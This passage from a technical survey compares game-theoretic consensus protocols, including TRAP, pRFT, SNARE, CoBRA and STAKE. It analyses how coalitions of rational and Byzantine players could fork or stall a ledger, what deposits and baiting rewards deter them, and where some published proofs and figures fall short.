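The first condition ensures that a fork needs enough rational conspirators to take part on both sides. The second prevents latecomers from qualifying for the reward. With k = 40 and t = 8, the two expressions are 84 and 96, both below 100. Ordinary consensus could not guarantee agreement here, because 48 players might deviate and it tolerates only 33.

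The paper illustrates the idea with seven generals, one rational and two Byzantine, but this example violates the paper's bound because the first expression is 1.5 + 6 = 7.5, which exceeds 7. With two rational generals and one Byzantine general, both expressions would be 6 and the bound would hold. Adding an eighth general to the original example would also satisfy the bound, but the quorum would then be six, so three conspirators could not cause a fork anyway.

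The coalition used to set the deposit also exceeds the bound, since one rational and 33 Byzantine conspirators among 100 players give 100.5. Of the coalitions within the bound, the one with two rational and 32 Byzantine players requires the largest deposit, just over 1.52% of G. The published figure of 3.03% is therefore safe but higher than necessary.

### Why some reward for betrayal is necessary

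Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli also prove that a partially synchronous protocol that tolerates just under n/3 Byzantine players needs a baiting strategy to be robust against a larger coalition of rational and Byzantine players. A baiting strategy is a way to make at least m conspirators prefer betraying the coalition to completing the fork.

The quorum in such a protocol is at most n − f, so the conspirators can complete one quorum with half of the honest players and another with the other half. Both quorums are still large enough if fewer than m conspirators withdraw, so the fork goes ahead unless at least m of them have a reason to stop it.

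The proof assumes that conspirators gain more from a successful fork than from agreement, even after any punishment. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh state this assumption explicitly in a similar theorem. If a player gains 1 from consensus and can lose at most P to punishment, a fork is still worthwhile when G/k is more than P + 1. A designer could avoid the theorem by limiting G and requiring deposits large enough to cover it, provided the honest players can seize the deposits after a fork. A protocol can also avoid it by tolerating fewer Byzantine players, which allows a larger quorum.

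The problem remains even if faulty players can only crash. *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2021) proves that without baiting, no protocol can withstand k rational players and t crashes if k + 2t ≥ n. For example, a protocol for five players that tolerates two crashes must have a quorum of three. A single rational player can form one quorum with two honest players and another with the other two. One rational player can therefore break agreement in a system designed for the maximum number of crashes.

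They also show that a consensus protocol that tolerates s Byzantine players can instead tolerate both s rational players and s crashes. With 100 players and a quorum of 67, it can tolerate 33 of each. A fork needs 34 players to vote twice, and crashed players can't vote twice, so the 33 rational players are too few to cause one. If all 33 crashes happen, the other 67 players are just enough to decide, and the rational ones will take part because they prefer a decision to none.

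### What if nobody else baits?

TRAP's deposit condition makes baiting worthwhile for a player who expects m − 1 others to bait. Srivastava and Gujar (2024), in *Towards Rational Consensus in Honest Majority*, consider a player who expects nobody else to bait. In the example with 100 players, a lone baiter can't stop the fork. It gets no reward and gives up its share of the money, so it does better by joining the fork. If all 40 rational players expect nobody else to bait, forking is also an equilibrium.

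The table shows what one rational player can expect, with G at $10 million, L at $100,000 and the money from a fork divided equally among all 40:

| Other players who bait | Join the fork | Bait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | $250,000 | nothing |
| 7 | $250,000 | $325,000 |
| 8 | −$100,000 | about $278,000 |

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli describe baiting as the dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the others do. The first row contradicts this. In a later paper, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh claim only that baiting is the best response once m − 1 others bait, but they do not discuss the equilibrium in which nobody baits.

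Srivastava and Gujar argue that rational players are more likely to choose the fork, since it pays all of them more than obeying the protocol. This is plausible, because players who can coordinate an attack can also agree not to bait. The reward for baiting also depends on coordination, but the players who bait have to hide their plans from the rest of the coalition.

They prove that the second equilibrium exists if k > 2 + f − t. With 100 players, the right-hand side is 2 + 33 − 8 = 27, and k is 40, so the theorem applies. When n = 3f + 1, as here, the condition is equivalent to requiring at least two baiters to stop the fork.

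The objection fails if one baiter is enough. With ten players, of whom three are rational and one is Byzantine, f is 3 and the quorum is 7. The six honest players split into two groups of three, and the four conspirators vote with both groups, giving each seven votes. If one rational player baits instead, each group is one vote short. The baiter is sure to win the reward of 3L if nobody else baits, and this is more than its share of the fork, G/3, if L is more than G/9. In that case, forking together is not an equilibrium in a single decision. The theorem doesn't apply either, since k = 3 is less than 2 + 3 − 1 = 4.

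Repeated decisions could bring the problem back. Srivastava and Gujar describe a coalition that forks in every round and breaks up for good if anyone baits. With L = G/8, a baiter in the ten-player example would win 3G/8 once, while a loyal member would get G/3 in every round. A member would gain more by staying loyal if they valued a gain in the next round at more than one ninth of the same gain now. But this assumes that the coalition can keep forking, even though an accountable protocol exposes its members after the first successful fork.

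TRAP is also not (k,t)-robust, even when one baiter is enough, because the three rational players in the last example would all gain if they forked and nobody baited. Baiting only gives each of them a reason to abandon that plan. This is closer to a coalition-proof equilibrium, which only has to withstand group deviations that no member would betray. That guarantee is weaker than (k,t)-robustness, but it may be enough against conspirators who can't trust one another.

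### Catching fraud without traitors

Srivastava and Gujar propose an alternative, pRFT (practical Rational Fault Tolerance), in which honest players look for fraud themselves. A leader proposes a block, and the players vote on it. They then exchange the votes they received, and the block becomes tentative if it has enough support. Finally, the players compare the signatures they have collected. If they find more than f players who signed conflicting messages, they publish the evidence and abandon the block. Otherwise they make it final. Any player who signed conflicting messages may lose its deposit.

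The protocol tolerates t < n/4 and t + k < n/2 under partial synchrony if rational players profit only from forks. Srivastava and Gujar prove that no protocol can handle coalitions of this size if the players profit from stopping or censoring the ledger.

With 101 players, pRFT tolerates 25 Byzantine ones and has a quorum of 76. Any two quorums share at least 2 × 76 − 101 = 51 players, but a coalition within the bound has at most 50 members, so it can't cause a fork, whatever its members want and even without deposits. The larger quorum prevents the fork, while the deposits discourage players from trying. This does not contradict the theorem that baiting is necessary, because that theorem covers protocols that tolerate nearly a third of players being Byzantine.

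Srivastava and Gujar claim that obeying pRFT is a dominant strategy. Their proof shows that a player who tries to cause a fork gets at most zero, and compares this with the zero for obeying. But an obedient player gets zero only if the protocol makes progress. If the other players stop that progress, the obedient player gets a negative payoff too. To establish dominance, the proof would have to compare the two strategies against the same behaviour by everyone else.

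Even if obeying is never worse than deviating, pRFT also has a bad equilibrium. Suppose 30 of the 101 players are rational, the other 71 are honest, and all the rational players stay silent. The honest players are five votes short of a quorum. If one rational player starts voting, they are still four short, so no player can improve its payoff alone. Everyone loses in this equilibrium, whereas the conspirators in TRAP's second equilibrium all profit. Rational players who can communicate therefore have good reason to leave pRFT's bad equilibrium but to stay in TRAP's.

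The protection also requires many messages. Their number in pRFT grows with the cube of the number of players, as it does in Polygraph, the accountable protocol that TRAP uses for its first stage.

### SNARE: one more round of voting

In March 2026, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh released a work-in-progress draft of SNARE, which adapts TRAP to n = 5f + 1 players. With 101 players, f is 20 and the quorum is 81. The final round described earlier, in which players confirm their predecisions, also requires 81 matching messages. Even without deposits, a coalition of up to 60 players can't produce two conflicting sets of 81 messages.

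The extra round is useful because a much smaller coalition can create conflicting predecisions. In the draft's example, 21 conspirators and all 80 honest players vote for A, but the network delivers enough votes to predecide A to only one honest player. The protocol then moves to a new leader. The conspirators now support B, and 60 of the remaining honest players join them to give B the 81 votes it needs. The other 79 honest players all predecide B. The final round adds one message delay, but players can keep working on the next block in the meantime.

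The safety proof covers only decisions based on 81 matching messages. In the draft, players who see two conflicting predecisions, each with its supporting votes, also choose between them by a fixed rule. In the example, one honest player has predecided A and 79 have predecided B. One of the 79 could receive 81 messages for B and decide B. If the rule selects A, another could see the votes for A first, apply the rule and decide A. This would be a fork with only 21 conspirators, and the proof does not rule it out. Dropping the rule would close this gap, but if the conspirators then stayed silent, B would have only 79 supporters and the players might never decide.

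For coalitions of 61 to 74 players, SNARE adds deposits and baiting, which raises the limit to about 73%. If a block is worth $10 million and the coalition has 20 Byzantine and 45 rational members, three baiters can stop the fork, and each player needs a deposit of only about $11,500. Deposits can be this small because a fork exposes at least 61 culprits, so the reward can be as large as 60 deposits. Even with a coalition of 74, which could create three branches, the required deposit is under 0.5% of the value of a block.

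The objection to TRAP also applies to these figures. One baiter is enough against 61 or 62 conspirators, but larger coalitions require at least two, so forking together is again an equilibrium for them.

The limit is 74 because the players have to choose a winner. After 61 culprits are excluded, the other 40 players have to reach consensus on that choice. A coalition of 74 may still have 13 members among them, which is just under a third, but a coalition of 75 may have 14, which is too many. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh suggest paying every baiter a fixed reward, so that the players don't have to choose a winner. This would raise the limit to 80 conspirators, but even for a fork into two branches, each deposit would have to be more than 1/61 of the gain, or about 1.6%.

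The draft also relaxes the bound for the original TRAP to

n > max(3t, 9(k + t)/5).

To complete a fork, the conspirators have to pass one another's encrypted messages to both groups of honest players. They can't leave out the baiters' messages, because they don't know which messages contain proofs of fraud. The baiters therefore qualify for the reward without TRAP's two original conditions. With 100 players, the limit on the coalition rises from 49 to 55. The example with seven generals now satisfies the bound, since the two expressions are 6 and 5.4.

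### What the safety figures leave out

A larger quorum makes a fork harder but a standstill easier. If q votes are needed to decide, a fork takes at least 2q − n conspirators, while n − q + 1 silent players can prevent any decision. For 101 players, the figures are:

| Protocol | Quorum | Conspirators needed for a fork | Silent players needed for a standstill |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP, if nobody baits | 68 | 35 | 34 |
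| pRFT | 76 | 51 | 26 |
| SNARE | 81 | 61 | 21 |

Requiring all 101 votes would prevent forks but let any one player stop the service. SNARE's 60% is therefore not directly comparable with the one third that ordinary consensus tolerates, because the one-third limit covers both safety and liveness. SNARE can guarantee liveness only if no more than 20 players are willing to stop the service.

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh assume that rational players prefer a decision to a standstill, so only Byzantine players would stay silent. But they also claim safety against players whose motives are unknown, who may well prefer a standstill. A coalition of 60 could freeze everyone else's money indefinitely, even though it could not spend its own twice.

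According to the draft, the protocol can remove conspirators who stop participating and lower its quorum accordingly. *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (2023) proves that this works against players who send conflicting messages. Either the honest players finish anyway, or they receive proofs of fraud, remove the culprits and then finish. The approach doesn't work against players who never send anything, because they leave no proof of fraud. Removing them without proof would be dangerous, since a long network delay could make honest players look silent too.

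## How many players can be selfish

A ledger needs a long series of decisions, and a coalition can adapt its plans from one decision to the next. Published limits on the size of coalition a ledger can withstand range from one third of the players to well over two thirds. Most of these results are compatible, even though some papers claim to achieve what others prove impossible. They differ in how much a coalition may steal, how users check payments and whether selfish players want the ledger to keep running.

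### Selfish players in small coalitions

*Solidus* (Abraham, Malkhi and colleagues, 2016) describes a cryptocurrency that needs no honest players. The Byzantine players and the largest rational coalition must together control less than one third of the computing power. If Byzantine players have 10% and the largest coalition has 20%, the remaining 70% may be just as selfish, provided they don't join that coalition.

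A committee approves transactions using a version of Castro and Liskov's replication protocol. To join it, a player solves a computational puzzle, as Bitcoin miners do, then proposes a batch of transactions and itself as the newest member. If the committee accepts, its oldest member leaves. On average, a player's share of the seats therefore matches its share of the computing power. At any given moment, a coalition with 25% of the power has about a 3% chance of holding the 34 seats it needs to fork a committee of 100. To fork a committee of 400 it needs 134 seats, and its chance of holding them is about one in 11,000.

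Abraham and colleagues assume that rational players need time to form new coalitions. This assumption may be optimistic where players already pool their resources. The later results therefore treat every rational player as a possible conspirator.

### The one-third limit for silent users

Avarikioti, Kokoris Kogias and colleagues proved in *CoBRA* (2025) that this change makes one third a limit on rational and Byzantine players combined, under partial synchrony and with the usual quorum. The users in their model are "silent", meaning that they accept a payment when shown a certificate with enough votes, and do not watch the voting or compare certificates with one another.

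Suppose there are 100 players and a quorum of 67. Of the players, 33 are Byzantine, one is rational and 66 are honest. Each has locked up a deposit, which it can withdraw after a notice period. The proof adds money to the argument about Alice, Bob and Carol. The network delays every message between two halves of the honest players, while the rational player conspires with the Byzantine ones and all 34 vote with both halves. Each half of 33 therefore sees 67 players voting. It can't rule out that the other half is faulty and will never vote, so it keeps adding payments to its own ledger. The rational player spends the same coins in both ledgers. Both ledgers also record the conspirators' requests to withdraw their deposits. The delay can outlast any notice period, so the conspirators get their deposits back before the two halves can compare evidence.

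Users can't protect themselves by waiting for a fixed time, because the delay may last longer. They can't demand more than 67 votes either, since 33 players might never vote. The fork is therefore profitable however large the deposit is. The ledger would have been safe with 33 Byzantine players and 67 honest ones, but replacing a single honest player with a rational one makes it unsafe.

A coalition of 34 might instead contain 8 Byzantine and 26 rational players. The fork now depends on many rational players voting twice, so the protocol could pay them to betray the coalition. Avarikioti and colleagues prove that no such payment is sure to work if there is no limit on what the conspirators can steal. For any deposit, there is a case in which each rational player double-spends more than the combined deposits of a quorum. The players don't need to start out rich, because while the network is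 divided they can collect their pay for voting, spend it in both ledgers and then collect more.

This second theorem applies when the quorum q satisfies

q ≤ t + k + ⌊h/2⌋,

where h is the number of honest players. In words, the coalition and half of the honest players can fill a quorum. A larger quorum avoids the theorem, as Avarikioti and colleagues point out. If there are at most t Byzantine players, users can insist on n − t votes, and the ledger can then withstand any k below n − 3t. With 100 players and t = 8, the quorum is 92, and any two quorums share at least 84 players. A coalition of 8 Byzantine and 75 rational players is one short of what it needs for a fork. But nine silent players can now stop the ledger, so it runs only if the rational players want it to.

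### When the players know how long messages can take

Synchrony allows larger coalitions even with the usual quorum, but only up to a limit. A coalition of 67 out of 100 players can fill a quorum on its own. It can produce certificates that no honest player has seen and show a different one to every user, spending the same coins each time. Nobody knows in advance how many users there will be, so no fixed deposit is sure to be large enough.

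Avarikioti and colleagues describe this as a limit of two thirds. Under their stricter formal theorem, a coalition at least as large as the group of honest players can break any such protocol. That would put the limit at one half and rule out their own protocol. The proof uses a coalition that can fill a quorum, which supports the two-thirds figure.

Their protocol, CoBRA, comes as close to this limit as possible. With n = 3f + 1 players, it withstands up to f Byzantine players and a total coalition of up to 2f, or 66 players out of 100. It assumes a known limit Δ* on message delays, which may be long. An existing replication protocol continues to produce certified blocks, and CoBRA changes the rule for treating them as final:

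- A player finalizes a block that is at least Δ* old if it has seen no conflicting block.
- Among newer blocks, it finalizes only as many as have a total value of at most D, the deposit of one player.
- If it sees two conflicting certified blocks, it stops finalizing.

Users accept a payment once the ledger contains 67 votes confirming that the block is final. At least one of these votes comes from an honest player, so the cap also limits what users can lose.

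Suppose 33 Byzantine and 33 rational players attack the 34 honest ones. They can create at most 34 branches, with one honest player in each. The 33 extra branches let them steal 33D, but all 33 rational players have to take part to reach 67 votes. Even if the Byzantine players give up their share, each rational player gains D and loses a deposit of D. A fork into two branches needs only 17 rational players, but it steals only D, which gives each of them D/17, so neither attack makes a profit. Withdrawing a deposit takes more than 2Δ*, because the conspirators may create the second branch almost Δ* after the first, and the news may take another Δ* to arrive.

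CoBRA also has to stop Byzantine players from paying rational ones to block certain transactions. It pays rewards only for periods in which at least 67 different players got a block accepted. The 66 conspirators therefore earn nothing if they shut out every honest player, and their money for bribes eventually runs out. This assumes the Byzantine players start with no spendable money. A player who takes money from outside the system counts as Byzantine in the model.

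Even so, following CoBRA exactly is not always a rational player's best choice. The player may earn more by accepting a bribe to delay a transaction than by including the transaction at once. Avarikioti and colleagues therefore prove a weaker property, that no rational player gains by helping to cause a fork or to block a transaction forever.

### The price of the cap

A cap of one deposit per period of Δ* could make a busy ledger very slow. CoBRA lifts the cap when more than about five sixths of the players have signed recent blocks on the same branch. With 100 players, this takes 85 signatures, at least 19 of them from the 34 honest players. No other branch can have that many honest signers, so users don't need to wait.

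Avarikioti and colleagues checked one million consecutive blocks on the Cosmos network, and over 99% of them exceeded the five-sixths threshold. The longest run below it lasted 147 blocks, or about 15 minutes. At the network's median volume of $17 million a day, users would transfer about $180,000 in that time, while the smallest deposit of any active player was about $470,000. On Ethereum, average daily participation has stayed above 99%.

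These figures suggest that CoBRA would rarely slow down either network in normal use. They don't cover attacks, in which conspirators could withhold signatures to bring back the cap, or 15-minute periods with unusually large payments. The cap also requires players to know what each transaction is worth, which is easy for payments in the ledger's own currency but harder for other assets. For those, the sender could declare a value, and a recipient who disagreed would wait longer.

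With 34 to 66 Byzantine players, deposits can't prevent a fork, because these players don't care about losing them, so CoBRA tries to protect users after a fork happens. Honest players stop finalizing, return to a state old enough to be free of conflicts, and agree on a set of blocks that includes every block a user may have accepted. They execute the conflicting branches one after another in a fixed order. When a payment fails because the sender has already spent the coins, they pay the recipient from the seized deposits. The loss is at most 33D, and the evidence exposes at least 34 culprits, so their deposits cover the loss and no new coins are needed.

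Recovery may be slow, because players take turns leading the search for an agreed set of blocks and each turn lasts 8Δ*. If Δ* is one hour, a single Byzantine leader can waste eight hours. The procedure also does nothing about attackers who refuse to vote.

### Players who would rather stop the ledger

Srivastava and Gujar proved two impossibility results for rational players who profit when the ledger stops or leaves out certain transactions. Both concern partially synchronous networks and coalitions of at least n/3 but fewer than n/2 players.

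In the model, a player that wants the ledger to stop gains α in every round without a new block and 0 in a normal round. It loses its deposit L only if there is evidence against it. With 100 players and a quorum of 67, a coalition of 34 can stop the ledger by staying silent, because only 66 players are left to vote. Each rational member gains α per round and keeps its deposit, because silence looks the same as a delayed message. Increasing L therefore does not deter these players from staying silent.

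A protocol that fined everyone whose vote failed to arrive would also fine honest players with slow connections, and an attacker who controlled the delays could choose which of them to fine.

The published proof has a gap. It relies on the claim that the honest players always need help from the coalition because a quorum is more than half of all players. But 60 honest players can fill a quorum of 60 without help. The proof works for protocols built to tolerate the maximum number of Byzantine players, as in the example with a quorum of 67.

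Lowering the quorum makes the ledger easier to fork. With 100 players, a quorum of 60 lets the ledger continue when 40 players are silent, but it also lets 20 players fork the ledger by voting twice. The protocol would have to rely on deposits to deter them, which is sure to work only if there is a limit on how much they can steal.

The second result concerns censorship. Suppose 40 of 100 players want to keep one person's payments off the ledger. When an honest player leads, the 40 stay silent until the round times out. When one of the 40 leads, that player proposes a block without the payments, and the honest players vote for it because it is valid. The ledger still grows in 40 of every 100 rounds, and nobody signs conflicting messages, but the victim's payments never appear.

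Under CoBRA's reward rule, nobody would be paid if players used this strategy, because only 40 different players would get blocks accepted. This would deter players who value the rewards more than the censorship, but the impossibility theorem is about players who value the censorship more.

### STAKE: two thirds without a known delay

In *STAKE*, Naderi and Gramoli (2026) claim that their protocol withstands coalitions of almost two thirds of the players under partial synchrony. With 100 players, it needs only 34 honest ones and allows up to 33 Byzantine ones. For every block, it repeats the two stages of TRAP, the earlier protocol that pays conspirators to expose a fork. All conspirators whose evidence arrives in time share the seized deposits equally. They also get their own deposits back as spendable money, but can't vote again for a fixed number of rounds.

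STAKE ties each player's deposit s to its liquidity ℓ, the money it can spend. A fork into ζ branches lets a player spend ℓ once on each branch and gain (ζ − 1)ℓ. Naderi and Gramoli call this a ζ-uple spending attack. With 66 conspirators and 34 honest players, there can be up to 34 branches, so a player could gain 33 times its liquidity.

A two-branch fork is the hardest to stop from within. Each branch then has 17 honest players and could have 83 votes, which is 16 more than it needs. It takes 17 betrayers to stop the fork. In general, the number is

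⌊(k + t)/2 − n/6⌋ + 1.

The required deposit depends on p, the probability that an attempt to isolate part of the network succeeds. Naderi and Gramoli model the network as a disk with the honest players spread evenly over it. Cutting the disk into two parts means blocking all messages across two radii. If the two attempts are independent, both succeed with probability p². They treat larger numbers of branches as too unlikely to matter.

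Let d be the number of Byzantine players whom the evidence exposes. If all k rational players betray, each receives ds/k. A player who joins the attack expects to gain p²ℓ and to lose s. Betrayal is better if

ds/k > p²ℓ − s, or s/ℓ > p²k/(d + k).

If the Byzantine players pay out their share of the stolen money as bribes, the expected gain rises to p²ℓ(1 + d/k), and the condition becomes s/ℓ > p².

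With equal numbers of rational and exposed Byzantine players and p = 0.001, a player with $1 billion to spend needs a deposit of $500, or $1,000 if there are bribes. With p = 0.1, the deposits are $5 million and $10 million.

### How hard is it to divide the network?

These small deposits depend on p being low and on the two cuts being independent. To support the first assumption, Naderi and Gramoli say they know of no successful double spend against Bitcoin since 2013. They add that players often connect through intermediaries, which hide the players' location and can be replaced if they fail. This is some evidence that isolating players is difficult, but it does not give a value for p.

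The even spread matters because any division of the network then requires two separate cuts. Suppose instead that 17 honest players are in one region and 17 in another, and all messages between the regions use one route. A single cut now divides them, so the probability of a division is p instead of p², and the deposit rises from $500 to $500,000.

The formula also allows for only two attempts, although attackers in the paper can make many attempts per block, as long as the number of attempts times p is below about 1.1. With p = 0.001 and 100 attempts, the chance that at least two succeed is about 0.46%, compared with 0.0001% in the formula. The deposit would then have to be about $2.4 million.

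A more basic difficulty is that the paper's model lets the Byzantine players control message delays until the network recovers. Taken literally, this means that every isolation attempt before then succeeds, so p is 1. The conspirators could then create all 34 branches, and a player with $1 billion would need a deposit of more than $16.5 billion, or $33 billion if there are bribes. STAKE's small deposits therefore depend on the network being hard to divide, which partial synchrony alone does not guarantee.

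The comparison between betraying and joining also assumes that at least 17 players betray. With fewer betrayers, the evidence may reach the honest players too late. A lone betrayer would have little to lose if attacks usually failed anyway. But if p were high, nobody betraying could again be an equilibrium, as in TRAP.

### Why repetition changes the game

An equilibrium for one decision may not determine how players behave over many. Suppose two conspirators each get 3 per round if both stay loyal and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each does better by betraying, whatever the other does. But if the game continues indefinitely, each can promise to stay loyal until the other betrays, and to betray in every round after that. Loyalty is then worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the value of a gain one round later relative to the same gain now.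 Betrayal is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Loyalty is at least as good if δ is one third or more.

This is an instance of the folk theorem. Broadly, if players in a repeated game are patient enough, they can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. When the same game repeats with nothing hidden, playing the one-round equilibrium every time is still an equilibrium, but there are many others. In a ledger, players also learn from earlier rounds who is likely to conspire, which may change their best choice in the next round.

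Srivastava and Gujar used such a threat to keep a coalition together against TRAP. Naderi and Gramoli answer that under STAKE, rational players earn more if they all betray than if they all stay loyal. In the example, this would be like raising the payoff for mutual betrayal from 1 to more than 3, so the players would no longer gain by keeping each other loyal. Betrayers also leave the committee for a while, and exposed attackers lose their deposits.

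This answer holds only while the deposits are large enough, so it depends on p too. Each player's deposit must also grow in proportion to its liquidity, whether that liquidity comes from honest trade or a successful fork.

### Why the limits differ

The table compares the assumptions. Every result except Solidus counts all rational players as possible members of one coalition.

| Result | Coalition | Network | Main protection against theft | Rational players want progress? |
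|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solidus | withstands under 1/3 | delays short compared with puzzle times | coalitions too small to fork | yes |
| CoBRA's impossibility theorems | 1/3 is enough to break the usual quorum | partially synchronous | none that is sure to work | yes |
| Srivastava and Gujar's impossibility theorems | 1/3 to 1/2 is enough | partially synchronous | not relevant | no |
| TRAP | withstands under 1/2 | partially synchronous | deposits and a limited gain | yes |
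| pRFT | withstands under 1/2 | partially synchronous | larger quorum | yes |
| SNARE | withstands about 60%, or 73% with deposits | partially synchronous | larger quorum, then a limited gain | yes |
| CoBRA | withstands under 2/3 | synchronous | cap on recent payments | yes |
| STAKE | withstands under 2/3 | partially synchronous but hard to divide | deposits tied to wealth | yes |

The more than two thirds of players that Solidus relies on may all be rational, as long as they don't join a large coalition. Naderi and Gramoli incorrectly write that these players must be honest.

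With 101 players, CoBRA's second theorem doesn't apply to pRFT with a coalition of 50, or to SNARE with a coalition of 60, because their quorums are too large for the coalition to fill with the help of half the honest players. The theorem applies to SNARE once the coalition reaches 61, and at that size SNARE starts to rely on deposits and a limit on the value of a block.

Another confirmation round with the same quorum would not be enough, because a coalition that can fill two conflicting quorums in one round can do it again in the next. The extra round helps in SNARE because it requires more votes than usual, and in TRAP and STAKE because it gives betrayers time to produce their evidence.

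TRAP and STAKE fall within the range of the theorem but avoid its result by limiting the gain from a fork. TRAP can assume a fixed gain because it covers a single decision, but a ledger has to enforce one. CoBRA caps recent payments, which requires a known limit on delays. STAKE links deposits to liquidity, which requires knowing how much money each player has, but its model assumes that nobody can tell whether several accounts belong to the same player. Naderi and Gramoli have in mind regulated blockchains that check players' identities. Such checks might reveal a player's own accounts, but in CoBRA's proof dishonest users can also supply the money for bribes, and their wealth does not count towards any player's deposit.

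Users can also protect themselves by waiting for any conflicting blocks to arrive before they accept a payment, instead of relying on a certificate alone. The design by Avarikioti, Sofikitis and Stefo described earlier does this. The theorems about silent users therefore don't apply to it, but it too requires a known limit on delays. If the network can separate users for any length of time, waiting does not guarantee that they will see the conflict.

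None of these measures makes a player vote if it prefers a standstill. In STAKE's limiting case of 34 honest, 33 rational and 33 Byzantine players, a decision takes 67 votes. If the Byzantine players stay silent, the decision needs every rational player's vote, and a single player that refuses can stop the ledger without leaving any proof of fraud.
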